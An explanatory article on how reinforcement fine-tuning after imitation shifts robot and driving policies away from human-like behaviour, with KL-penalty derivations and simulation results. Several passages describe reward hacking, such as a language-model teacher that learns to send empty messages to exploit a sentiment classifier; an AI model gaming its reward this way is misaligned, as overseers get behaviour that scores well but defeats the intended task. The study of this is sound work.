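# Does reinforcement fine-tuning erode the human-likeness that imitation gives robots and other embodied agents?

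## Learning from people first and from trial and error second

Many robots, driving systems and game characters acquire their behaviour in two stages. First, a neural network learns to copy recordings of people doing a task. Then it attempts the task repeatedly, each attempt earns a score, and an algorithm adjusts the network so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The first stage tends to produce behaviour that looks roughly like a person's, because the recordings contain only human behaviour. The second stage is meant to raise the score, whether or not the behaviour still looks human. Losing that resemblance could matter to people who share a kitchen or a road with such a machine, because they have to guess what it will do next. More people may soon be in that position, since the robotics researcher Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, expects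 the whole field to settle on this order, as language modelling did, with large-scale imitation followed by practice in simulation.

### Copying a demonstrator

A policy is the learned rule that turns what an agent observes into an action. For a robot arm, the observation might be a camera image plus the current joint angles, and the action might be the next set of joint angles. To give the policy something to copy, developers often use teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot through the task using linked controls. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) describes how a recording of this, called a demonstration, becomes training data. A computer stores the robot's state and the camera images at each moment. The policy, a neural network, predicts the next action from these, and training reduces the difference between its prediction and what the operator did. This supervised copying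 is called behaviour cloning.

Many current robot policies are vision-language-action models, or VLAs. Developers pretrain a large network on images and text, then train it on robot demonstrations until it can take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao et al., 2025) uses the open-source OpenVLA. Its core is a language model, which can only output tokens (the numbered units of text it works in), so OpenVLA divides the range of each number in a movement command into 256 bins and assigns one token to each bin. It then chooses a movement much as a language model chooses the next word. Other VLAs output continuous movements directly, usually a short sequence at a time.

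A cloned policy's small mistakes compound in a robot, because each action affects what the robot sees next. If the robot reaches a centimetre too far to the left, its next camera image shows a scene that the demonstrations may never have included. The policy's prediction there is worse, which takes the robot further from the demonstrations. An image classifier doesn't have this problem, since mislabelling one photograph doesn't affect the next. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the resulting bound on the policy's shortfall grows with the square of the task's length. A task of T steps has T chances to slip, and one slip can spoil every step that follows. In the notation of *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021), a per-step error rate of ε therefore gives a bound on the order of T²ε, compared with Tε if mistakes had no after-effects. For a task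 of 100 steps with one wrong choice in 10,000, T²ε is 1 and Tε is 0.01.

Those results suit discrete choices, such as chess moves. Robot movements are continuous, and the theoretical results for continuous actions are worse. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that a smooth, deterministic imitator can make errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the expert is equally smooth and the physical system damps disturbances on its own. The proof concerns a family of problems constructed to be hard, so errors may well grow more slowly in tasks such as folding a towel. They also found that two techniques in current use reduce these errors. Action chunking commits the robot to several actions before it observes again, and a diffusion policy generates each action by gradually removing noise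 from a random guess.

An older remedy, DAgger, keeps the expert involved during training. The learner acts, the expert supplies the right action for the situations the learner reaches, and those corrections join the training data. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) tests the method on steering a car in a racing game. It works, but it takes up a person's time for as long as learning continues.

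### Practising against a score

Reinforcement fine-tuning replaces most of that supervision with a task reward, the score that training maximises. This reward is often simple. In Liu and colleagues' simulated pick-and-place task, the robot earned 0.1 for grasping and holding the right object and 1.0 for putting it in the right place. Training starts from the cloned policy and repeats three steps. The policy attempts the task with some randomness in its choices. The algorithm then estimates each action's advantage, which is how much better the outcome was than expected from that situation. Finally, it raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others.

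*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2026) used both stages to train real two-armed robots to fold T-shirts. The VLA first trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations covering many tasks and machines, and then on demonstrations of folding. Four robots then made 300 attempts per round on their own, and people marked each attempt as a success or a failure. Each attempt lost one point per time step, and failed attempts also received a large penalty, so the fastest acceptable fold scored highest. A second network learned to predict how many steps remained until success. Actions that beat this prediction by a set margin got the text label "Advantage: positive" in the training data, and the rest got a negative label. The policy then trained on all the labelled data, and afterwards the robot always ran with the positive label as an input. Most methods adjust the probabilities of actions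 directly instead, but the effect is similar. The first round brought the success rate above 90%, and two rounds raised the number of shirts folded per hour by half.

In a stricter version of the task, a fold counted only if the collar ended up centred and facing upward, and each attempt began from a position in which the cloned policy often got this wrong. Two rounds of 600 attempts brought success to 97%. The collar came out right because the definition of success required it. That definition did not cover how the arms moved, so a lurching fold and a graceful one earn the same score if they take equally long and pass the same inspection.

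Developers accept this because cloning alone isn't reliable enough. Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026) write in *EXPO-FT* that pretrained VLAs consistently fall short of the reliability that real deployment needs. One reason is that demonstrations don't cover every situation a robot meets. Liu and colleagues watched a cloned policy keep trying to grasp an object it was already holding, and keep moving towards an object's old position after the object had moved. Their fine-tuned policy recovered in such situations, and it did 42.6% better than the cloned one on unfamiliar objects and tables. However, their demonstrations came from a motion-planning program and the robot was simulated, so the results are evidence about filling gaps in the demonstrations, but not about human style.

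The other reason is that an imitator can at best match its demonstrations, as Amin and colleagues note, and demonstrations are slow. Nam, Cho and colleagues (2025) point out in *SpeedAug* that people move cautiously when recording them, to make sure the run succeeds. Their method first clones artificially sped-up copies of the demonstrations, then has the policy practice with a reward that shrinks the longer success takes. If each step multiplies the reward by 0.99, for instance, success after 100 steps is worth about 0.37 and success after 50 steps about 0.61. In simulation, the resulting policy was two to three times faster than the original clone. On a real robot, 16 minutes of practice raised throughput by a factor of 1.8.

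### Three ways to resemble a person

Human-likeness can concern motion, strategy or convention. Motion is how the body moves. *The Missing Touch* (Kota, Reardon and Colgate, 2026) describes how a person reaching for a cup speeds up and slows down along a smooth, bell-shaped curve, and how the hand settles on the handle without overshooting. Strategy is the way a person chooses to do the task. In a study reported in *Characterizing Input Methods for Human-to-robot Demonstrations* (Praveena, Subramani and colleagues, 2019), 24 people stacked blocks, one of which was upside down, and most of them flipped that block by turning it within the hand. Convention is what other people present expect. Someone who holds out a hand for a cup expects to be given it, and someone who meets a robot in a doorway expects a sign of who will go first. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani,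 Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) counts unclear signals in both situations as failures that can happen even while the robot performs its task correctly.

An agent can keep one kind of human-likeness and lose another. In the block-stacking study, people using tongs could no longer turn the block in their fingers, so they twisted the whole arm, as a robot with a two-finger gripper would. Their strategy changed, but the smoothness of their movement hardly did. Average jerk, the rate of change of acceleration and a common measure of roughness, was 0.04 m/s³ with tongs and 0.03 m/s³ with the bare hand, a difference within the noise. A robot could likewise reach with a humanlike, bell-shaped speed profile but put a cup on the table when someone is holding out a hand for it.

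Observers do not seem to weigh every feature equally either. In *Robot Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2026), 21 people judged a robot's handwriting and then rated, from 1 to 5, how much different features had influenced their sense of its human-likeness. Positioning scored 3.71 and the order of the movements 3.57, while speed came last at 2.81. The sample was small and the ratings were self-reported. If the pattern holds for other tasks, a robot that only became faster would lose less apparent human-likeness than one that changed the order of its movements.

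Predictability is separate from human-likeness. Pagliarani and colleagues define it as how well a robot's motion matches what an observer who knows the goal expects. They distinguish it from legibility, which is how quickly the motion reveals the goal to an observer who does not know it. Neither definition requires the robot to resemble people, and a lift is predictable without doing so. Human behaviour can also be hard to predict, as when someone is late for a train. A predictable robot is not necessarily safe, since the motion an observer expects may be harmful.

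Still, human-likeness and predictability overlap in practice. *Differences of Human Perceptions of a Robot Moving* (2020) describes an earlier study in which familiarity with a robot arm made its movements easier to predict, though how much easier depended on how natural the movements were. Pagliarani and colleagues propose using human demonstrations to estimate what observers expect. They reason that the motion a person would choose is evidence of the motion that person would find predictable. If a robot loses human-likeness, that is therefore a reason to check whether its motion is still predictable.

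### Close to the data, or close to people

Teleoperated demonstrations are a distorted record of how people move. In a study by Praveena and colleagues, participants took 44 seconds to finish two stacking tasks with bare hands and 715 seconds by teleoperation, while jerk rose from 0.03 to 0.22 m/s³. They were novices using 2019 equipment, so a trained operator today would probably show a smaller gap, but the gap has not closed. In *A Controlled Comparison of Manual and Teleoperated Intraocular Instrument Motion* (2026), participants moved an eye-surgery instrument both ways. On the fourth trial, the median time was 37 seconds by hand and 111 by teleoperation, and the movement broke into 58 segments instead of 16.5. Practice narrowed both gaps but had no detectable effect on the speed of the instrument's tip, which under teleoperation stayed at about a quarter of the manual speed.

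Kota and colleagues attribute much of the problem to missing touch. Their operators had to press one of two adjacent buttons without seeing them. With no sensation at the fingertip, some pressed at random spots until the right button went down, which no one does with a bare finger. A display that reproduced the contact pattern on the operator's fingertip brought the movements closer to natural ones, and policies benefited too. In a second task, rolling a peg, a VLA trained on demonstrations with touch deviated 31% less from bare-handed human movement than one trained on demonstrations without it.

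A policy cloned from an operator's demonstrations inherits the operator's pauses and fumbles along with the skill. If reinforcement fine-tuning removes them, the policy drifts from its data but may move closer to how a person handles the object directly. Drift from the imitation-trained policy can therefore rise while drift from human behaviour falls.

For drift from the imitation-trained policy, the standard yardstick is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For each possible action, take the logarithm of its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, then average these logarithms, weighting each by how often the new policy takes that action. Identical policies give zero. Suppose a cloned policy picks up a cup by the handle 90% of the time and by the rim 10% of the time, and after fine-tuning the split is 50–50. The divergence of the new policy from the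 old, in natural logarithms, is

0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51.

If the clone had held the cup by the rim only once in a thousand times, the same 50–50 split would give about 2.76, because the measure rises steeply when a policy starts doing something its predecessor almost never did. Some training methods penalize the policy for this divergence from a frozen copy of the clone, called the anchor policy. This penalty is the KL penalty. It is calculated only from probabilities, so it is the same whether or not the person waiting for the cup minds fingers on the rim.

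### Two rival expectations

One view is that reinforcement will erode the human style because the reward contains no term for it. A time penalty actively discourages that style, since a pause before handing something over or a wide berth around a bystander lowers the reward. There are some signs of this shift. Liu and colleagues found that their fine-tuned policy ranged over a wider workspace and used more gripper orientations than the cloned policy, which kept to the paths in its demonstrations. Amin and colleagues restart every round of training from the pretrained network instead of the latest one because they found that this helped to avoid drift over repeated rounds.

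Fine-tuning may instead change little, because it starts from human behaviour and can reinforce only what the robot tries. The robot tries what the clone already does, plus some random variation. Amin and colleagues list this as a weakness of their system, which depends on the policy's own randomness and on human corrections to discover anything new. The same limit could protect human-likeness, because a manoeuvre the robot never tries can't earn a reward. The survey *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) likewise describes reinforcement fine-tuning as improving pretrained policies while preserving their prior capabilities. But a robot can keep its ability to fold shirts and still start folding them in a way no person would. The effect on human-likeness depends largely on how often the clone produces unusual actions and how strongly the reward favours them.

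## What theory predicts about drift and the KL penalty

If training includes a KL penalty, a short formula gives the policy that perfect training would reach, based on how often the clone behaves unusually and how much extra reward that behaviour earns. Real training usually stops earlier, but the formula still shows which way training pushes the policy, and how hard.

### The objective and its optimum

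The objective is the expected reward minus a charge for leaving the anchor policy. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, write it in essentially this form:

J(π) = E[r(a)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π is the policy in training, π₀ is the anchor policy, r(a) is the average reward for behaviour a, and β is the penalty for each unit of divergence. The cited work is about language models, so a stands for a whole piece of text. For a robot, a can stand for a whole way of doing a task.

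To find the best policy, write both terms as sums over the possible behaviours:

J(π) = Σ π(a) r(a) − β Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/π₀(a))

The probabilities must add up to 1, so a Lagrange multiplier λ enters for that constraint. At the optimum, the derivative with respect to each π(a) is zero:

r(a) − β [ln(π(a)/π₀(a)) + 1] + λ = 0

Rearranging gives ln π(a) = ln π₀(a) + r(a)/β + c, where c collects the terms that are the same for every behaviour. Taking exponentials, and choosing c so that the probabilities add up to 1, gives

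π*(a) = π₀(a) × exp(r(a)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π₀(b) × exp(r(b)/β) over all behaviours b. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) follows the same steps and describes the result as the base policy, tilted exponentially by the reward. In a comparison of two behaviours Z cancels:

π*(a)/π*(b) = π₀(a)/π₀(b) × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

*GARDO* (2025), a paper on diffusion models, uses this version to explain how a model becomes more likely to produce poor outputs that a flawed reward scores highly.

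The theory partly supports both of the rival expectations about human-likeness. If two behaviours earn the same reward, the exponential equals 1 and their ratio stays the same as in the clone, whatever β is. A robot that takes a cup by the handle nine times as often as by the rim would keep doing so, provided both grips work equally well. But if the reward favours the rim, the ratio shifts towards it by a factor that grows exponentially with the difference in reward. A behaviour that the clone never produces keeps a probability of zero, whatever its reward.

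Korbak and colleagues point out that the formula is Bayes' rule. The anchor policy is the prior, exp(r(a)/β) is the likelihood, and the optimal policy is the posterior. Choosing a small β means treating the reward as strong evidence. Without the penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring behaviour, and they argue that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. They cite cases from tasks such as translation and dialogue in which maximising reward made language models less fluent and more repetitive. They concede that the Bayesian reading offers limited guidance on choosing settings such as β.

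For a robot, the evidence is the weak point because a success signal shows only which behaviours succeed. Fine-tuning therefore shifts probability towards any way of moving that tends to go with success, and only the prior contains information about how a person would have done the task. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) accepts the Bayesian reading but notes that, in language models, explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the policy has moved a set distance. If this also holds for robots, when training stops may matter as much as β.

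### Grasping or pushing

Consider a robot that has to move a block to a target. Its clone grasps the block in 97% of attempts, and half of those attempts succeed. In the other 3% it pushes the block along the table, which works 90% of the time. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the average rewards are 0.5 and 0.9. At β = 0.1, the two weights before normalisation are

grasp: 0.97 × exp(0.5/0.1) = 0.97 × 148.4 ≈ 144

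push: 0.03 × exp(0.9/0.1) = 0.03 × 8,103 ≈ 243

The probability of pushing is therefore 243/(144 + 243), or 63%. Other values of β lead to very different behavior. The table gives divergences in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and its last column assumes 150 steps per attempt.

| β | Share of pushes | Success rate | Total KL | KL per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor policy | 3% | 51% | 0 | 0 |
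| 1 | 4% | 52% | 0.003 | 0.00002 |
| 0.1 | 63% | 75% | 1.55 | 0.010 |
| 0.05 | 99% | 90% | 3.41 | 0.023 |

At β = 1 almost nothing changes. Once β falls below about 0.115, the robot pushes more often than it grasps, and at 0.05 it almost never grasps. A developer who watched only the success rate would see steady improvement. Robots have made this kind of switch in practice. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used the same formula to predict when a robot would start acting on the wrong object more often.

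No single value of β is safe for every task, because the optimum depends on the reward gap divided by β. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) proves a general version of this for language models: for any share below 100%, there is a finite ratio above which the optimum puts at least that share of its probability on one strategy. In the block example, the optimum reaches 99% pushing at a ratio of about 8. In the paper's experiments on mathematical reasoning, the runs with a KL penalty eventually collapsed as well. A developer who finds a good β for one task can't assume that it will work for another where the shortcut has a larger reward advantage.

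In the last column of the table, a divergence of only 0.01 nats per step accompanies a change in how the robot does most of its attempts. The total divergence is the sum of the per-step divergences along the paths that the new policy takes, and here it is 1.55 nats over 150 steps. The old and new policies probably act alike while the arm approaches the block, and again after it has committed to grasping or pushing. Most of the 1.55 nats would then come from the few steps where the arm commits to one strategy, and averaging over all 150 steps hides how large the divergence is there.

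Another robot might keep grasping but shift every movement slightly. If its actions follow a normal distribution, shifting the mean by about a seventh of a standard deviation at every step also adds 0.01 nats per step, so its total divergence is the same as that of the robot that mostly pushes. An onlooker might not notice the slight shift but would almost certainly notice the switch to pushing. The KL divergence doesn't distinguish a drift in motion from a drift in strategy, so a developer would have to look at what the robot does.

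The formula also applies to choices made step by step, with the immediate reward replaced by the expected future reward minus the expected future penalties (*Provable Benefits of Regularization*, 2026). A small early movement can therefore become much more likely because of what it leads to. For example, if a slight tilt of the gripper makes a later push easier, training reinforces the tilt even though the tilt itself earns no reward.

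### What each direction of the penalty forbids

KL divergence is not symmetric, so its two directions penalize different changes to the policy. The objective above uses KL(π ‖ π₀), which most papers call reverse KL and which averages over the new policy's actions. Forward KL, KL(π₀ ‖ π), averages over the anchor's actions.

Reverse KL becomes infinite if the new policy does anything that the anchor never does, but it penalizes abandoning old habits much less. If the anchor pushes the block in 3% of attempts and the new policy always pushes, the reverse KL is only ln(1/0.03), or about 3.5 nats. Forward KL becomes infinite if the new policy completely stops doing something the anchor does, but its penalty for new behavior can be small. If the new policy throws the block in 10% of attempts, which the anchor never did, and otherwise keeps the old mixture of grasps and pushes, the forward KL is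 only −ln 0.9, or about 0.11 nats.

Reverse KL looks safer for someone standing near the robot, since a thrown block is worse than an unexpected push. But it does little to preserve the ordinary human way of doing the task if the anchor also contains a rare alternative that earns a higher reward.

Forward KL has a different optimum, which *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives for language models. Repeating the Lagrange calculation gives

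π(a) = β π₀(a) / (λ − r(a))

with λ larger than the highest reward and chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. For the block at β = 0.1, this robot pushes 76% of the time, more than the 63% under reverse KL. At β = 0.05 the order reverses: it still grasps in 12% of attempts, compared with 1%. At β = 0.01 grasping survives at 2.4%, while under reverse KL it has all but vanished. Forward KL preserves a remnant of the old strategy, then, and a remnant may not help people much if they have to predict what the robot will do on most attempts.

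*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026) argues that the reward, the anchor and β jointly determine the optimum, so the textbook labels "mode-seeking" for reverse KL and "mass-covering" for forward KL are misleading. The labels suggest that forward KL would keep a policy varied, but with weak penalties or equal rewards, both directions tend to concentrate on few behaviours. The paper treats this as a defect, since a rare solution stays rare even when it is as good as the common one. The equal-reward case favours human-likeness, however, because the common behaviour is the one that people demonstrated.

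*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that in chess, Go and Diplomacy, search kept close to a policy trained on human play was stronger than imitation alone and predicted human moves at least as well. But a robot arm has many more possible actions than these games have legal moves, and a much smaller record of human behavior to imitate.

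### Why discounted reward favours haste

Most reinforcement learning for control discounts the future. In the version that Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, use for simulated robots, the total that training maximises is

Σ γᵏ [r(k) − β KL(k)]

where k counts the steps, KL(k) is the divergence at step k, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later successes worth less, as in *SpeedAug*.

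Suppose a robot can hand over a cup in two ways. The careful way takes 150 steps and succeeds 95% of the time. The hurried way takes 100 steps and succeeds 85% of the time, so it fails three times as often. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the careful handover is worth 0.95 × 0.99¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.21 and the hurried one 0.85 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.31, so training favors the hurried one. With γ above about 0.998, the careful handover is worth more. Developers often choose γ for numerical convenience, but their choice can determine whether the robot rushes.

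The KL penalty slows this shift but doesn't remove its cause. If the clone hurries in 5% of handovers and β is 0.05, the odds of hurrying rise by a factor of about 7.5, which raises the share of hurried handovers from 5% to 28%. The penalty also adds a little time pressure, because a policy that differs from the anchor at every step is penalized at every step and can avoid the remaining penalties by finishing early. At β = 0.1 and a divergence of 0.01 nats per step, 50 extra steps lower the return by at most 0.05, about half the difference that discounting makes in this example.

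A reward for success alone doesn't favor speed unless it is discounted or combined with a penalty for each time step. Any pressure to hurry therefore comes from how developers write the reward, and they often want it, as Amin and colleagues did when they penalized their shirt-folding robots for every time step. Some of the pauses that training removes may come from an operator's hesitation or clumsy teleoperation. But discounting and time penalties discourage those pauses just as much as ones that give the other person time to take hold of a cup.

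### Where the demonstrations run out

A KL penalty compares the new policy with what the anchor would do in the same situation. This comparison is informative about human-likeness if the anchor was trained on human behavior in similar situations. But reinforcement fine-tuning takes robots into different situations, partly because fine-tuned policies explore more and partly because new strategies lead to new arrangements of objects. If no operator ever pushed a block to the edge of a table, the anchor's prediction there is an extrapolation, and staying close to it is no evidence that the robot is acting as a person would.

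Rudner and colleagues show how badly this can go. Their anchors output a bell curve for each action, with a mean μ₀ and a standard deviation σ₀. If the new policy has mean μ and the same standard deviation, the divergence is

KL = (μ − μ₀)² / (2σ₀²)

A movement 1 cm away from the anchor's action incurs a penalty of 0.5 nats if σ₀ is 1 cm, and 50 nats if σ₀ is 1 mm. They found that σ₀ collapsed towards zero away from the data, because ordinary behaviour cloning trains the network to fit the demonstrations but not to be uncertain elsewhere. The penalty therefore became enormous in the states where the anchor's actions were worst. Ideally, σ₀ would be large in unfamiliar states, which would keep the penalty there mild.

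To isolate the cause, one experiment fixed the anchor's average movements at a level that reached 60% of the best performance and varied only its variance. Smaller variances produced larger penalties, larger gradients and less stable learning. Another experiment, in a simulated door-opening task, compared anchors with the same average movements but different estimates of uncertainty. Those average movements alone opened the door about 80% of the time. With standard neural-network estimates of uncertainty, the penalty made the fine-tuned policies worse than the anchor, and their success rate never exceeded 20%.

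Rudner and colleagues' remedy is an anchor built from a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data. With it, the door-opening policy succeeded nearly every time. This looks like a solution for performance but not for style, because an anchor that is properly uncertain in an unfamiliar state allows almost any movement there. An overconfident anchor would instead pull the robot towards a meaningless movement. Neither contains information about what a person would have done. Rudner and colleagues measured reward and success, and some of their demonstrations came from a trained policy, so the experiments do not test human-likeness.

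Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose basing the penalty on the states that a policy reaches, because a small change in action probabilities can lead to very different states. They compare occupancy measures, which record how often each policy is in each state and takes each action there, with later steps counting for less. A wheeled robot that steers slightly to one side at every step may end up in a part of the room that no operator ever entered, even though its action divergence is small.

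In simulators of traffic, a pandemic and blood-sugar control, and in language-model training, an occupancy penalty, which discourages changes in the states a policy visits, gave better results on the true objective than the usual penalty on actions. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports less success in small gridworlds. In many cases, no penalty weight made the intended policy score higher than both the original policy and the one that exploited the reward. A policy that improves on the original also has to visit new states, and the penalty discourages those visits as well as harmful ones. An occupancy penalty would at least apply when a robot is in the wrong part of the room, but it would apply to an abrupt handover only if the recorded state includes the hand's speed and the other person's position.

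### A small distance from an imitator

Even in familiar situations, the KL penalty ties the policy to a model of the demonstrators rather than to the demonstrators themselves. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this difference can defeat the penalty. Its first argument is that a policy can have a small KL divergence from a good imitator and still diverge widely from the person imitated. Suppose an operator never drops a cup into the sink, but the clone, trained on limited data, does so 1% of the time. The operator's divergence from the clone is only −ln 0.99, or 0.01 nats, so by the usual measure the clone is an excellent imitator. A fine-tuned policy that also drops 1% of cups has zero divergence from the clone but infinite divergence from the operator, because it sometimes does something the operator never does.

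Their main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of the demonstrations and gives shorter programs more weight. The proof builds a cheap route to bad behaviour:

1. Take any program that has predicted the demonstrator well so far.
2. Add an instruction: after some event that has never yet happened, switch to maximising the reward. If the event and the reward are simple to describe, this lengthens the program by only a few bits.
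3. Until the event occurs, the old and new programs make identical predictions, so no amount of past data can favour one over the other.
4. When it does occur, the imitator still gives the reward-maximising behaviour a probability of at least 2⁻ⁿ relative to the original, where n is the number of added bits. The policy can switch at a total cost of about n bits of divergence, however long it then runs.

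More demonstrations help only by leaving fewer simple events that have not yet happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this protection grows extraordinarily slowly. They note that self-driving cars still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

Nobody can run such an imitator, so Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on a language model. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, while Mixtral, an open language model, played the student and also served as the anchor. A classifier scored each student reply from 0 to 1 for positive sentiment, and that score was the agent's reward. They had found that a fixed penalty either failed to restrain the agent once it discovered a rewarding strategy or stopped it from learning at all, so they capped the total divergence for each conversation at 10 or 20 nats.

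With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then replied with empty messages too, which the classifier scored as neutral, at 0.5. The first few empty messages used much of the teacher's budget. After that, further empty messages added little divergence, because the anchor also gave high probability to continuing an established pattern. Lengthening the conversations without raising the budget reduced the divergence per token, but empty messages were at least as frequent as before. Another language model, asked which teacher was better, chose the original over the 20-nat teacher in 89% of comparisons.

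The experiment also distinguishes drift from the clone and drift from human data. A behaviour with a probability of about 1 in 22,000 under the clone can become common in a policy within 10 nats of it. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who repeatedly answers with silence. If they are right, the agent was further from human data than from the clone, which is the only distance the KL penalty measured.

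It is unclear how much of this applies to robots. The theorem relies on an imitator that fails to rule out any behaviour, whereas the anchors in Rudner and colleagues' experiments ruled out too much. A VLA that assigns probabilities to 256 bins could have either fault, and neither paper tested one. Silence is also an unusually simple behaviour, and a robot that repeated one simple movement would usually fail its task. The warning applies most directly where such a movement can earn the reward, and to long tasks, where the initial KL penalty for switching behaviour is spread over many steps.

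Cohen and colleagues propose an anchor that assigns each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the demonstrator gives it. If one plausible model gives zero probability to the operator dropping cups into the sink, so does the anchor. The anchor assigns the leftover probability to asking a person for help. With high probability, a policy that stays close to this anchor is at least as close to the demonstrator. Cohen and colleagues know of no practical way to compute the anchor, and a robot that stopped to ask at every doubtful moment would lose much of the benefit of training on its own.

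### Drift without a penalty

Some fine-tuning uses no KL penalty. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that reinforcement still tends to stay near its starting point if it is on-policy, meaning that the policy learns from its own current attempts. With a reward of 1 or 0, each round of training resembles imitating only the successful attempts. Keeping only the successes is the smallest change, measured by reverse KL, that makes every attempt succeed. Under certain conditions, repeated rounds lead to the policy closest to the original among all those that always succeed. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that the proof treats the task as a single choice and assumes a family of policies that neural networks don't generally form.

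The proof also assumes that some policy always succeeds, and the outcome for the block depends on whether that is true. If half the grasps fail because of something the robot controls, such as the angle of the gripper, training can keep the good grasps and drop the bad ones. The closest policy that always succeeds then pushes in 0.027/0.512 of attempts, or about 5%, so the robot has become more reliable without changing its strategy. If the grasps instead fail by chance, because the block is slippery and no angle helps, no policy always succeeds, and each round of training multiplies the odds of pushing by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The share of pushes passes half after six rounds and reaches 92% after ten. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising expected reward itself causes this sort of concentration by favouring the best-scoring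 outcome, and that a KL penalty only counteracts it.

Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments support the claim that reinforcement causes less drift than supervised fine-tuning on outside data. They trained a language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and the VLA OpenVLA on picking up a can in simulation, all without a KL penalty. At similar performance on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement kept more of their earlier abilities, which for the robot meant opening and closing drawers.

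In a digit-classification task small enough to run many variants, forward KL on the new task predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.96, compared with 0.93 for reverse KL. For the language models, the R² for forward KL was 0.71. Supervised training on labels constructed to be as close as possible to the original model's own outputs caused even less forgetting than reinforcement did. The protection therefore comes from staying close to the original model rather than from reinforcement itself.

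The robot result is limited evidence about human-likeness, because a robot can still open drawers after it has started picking up cans in a way no person would. The supervised data in that experiment came from another robot policy, and the comparison doesn't show how far reinforcement moves a policy relative to leaving it untrained. *Simple Recipe Works* (Hu, Shim and colleagues, 2026) also found little forgetting when simulated VLAs learned a series of tasks by reinforcement, but this depended on a large pretrained model, on-policy learning and restricting the weight changes to a compact form. Removing any one of these increased forgetting significantly.

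The block example suggests that developers could check, before training, whether the clone's failed grasps differ from its successful ones in ways that the policy can observe and control. If they do, reinforcement can raise the success rate by improving the grasp. If they don't, and a rare alternative succeeds more often, training will tend to favour the alternative.

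## Simulated driving and games with and without a human anchor

In a simulator, researchers can train the same agent with and without a human anchor and compare its behaviour, or keep the anchor and change the reward. Studies of driving and board games take both approaches. They test more directly than theory can whether rewards make behaviour less human-like and whether a KL penalty prevents this.

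### Self-play driving with half an hour of human data

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, trained simulated road users by self-play, in which copies of one policy controlled every car, cyclist and pedestrian in a scene. The scenes came from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of nine-second recordings of real traffic. Each recording supplied the map, the agents' starting positions and their destinations, which were the places where their real counterparts ended up. An agent earned 1 point for reaching its destination and lost 1 point for colliding or leaving the road. The reward did not cover lanes, speed or keeping a distance. Training lasted 20 billion steps of a tenth of a second each, or about 63 years of driving, and took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

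A second version of the policy had the same reward plus a KL penalty for diverging from an anchor. The anchor was a frozen policy trained to imitate the people who drove Waymo's recording cars, from samples of 10 minutes to 30 hours of their driving. The penalty used forward KL, which mainly discourages the policy from making the anchor's usual actions unlikely. It applied in every situation that self-play produced, including many that were not in the recordings.

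For the main test, the researchers put one trained car into 10,000 unseen recordings while all other road users followed their recorded paths. They called a collision at-fault if the car was moving towards a road user in front of it. The realism score comes from a public Waymo benchmark and measures how closely simulated traffic matches recorded traffic in speeds, distances and positions on the road. The ranges in the table cover anchors cloned from 30 minutes and from 3 hours of driving.

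| Measure | Self-play alone | Self-play with anchor |
|---|---|---|
| At-fault collisions | 2.1% | 0.6–0.7% |
| Share of those that changed the car's speed by over 15 mph | 23.3% | 2.0% |
| Drives that left the road | 0.6% | 1.2–1.4% |
| Realism score | 0.680 | 0.725 |
| Average steps per drive | 38 | 64 |
| Error along the direction of travel | 13.33 m | 5.56 m |
| Error to the side | 2.39 m | 1.27 m |

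The errors are distances between the simulated car and the human driver's position in the recording. Without the anchor, most of the error lay along the direction of travel, so the car followed roughly the human's route but far too fast. It squeezed through narrow gaps and swerved around other road users, whereas the anchored car waited for them to pass. The anchored car also kept longer following distances and gave way at junctions. These descriptions of driving behaviour come from watching videos, but the step counts and errors are consistent with them.

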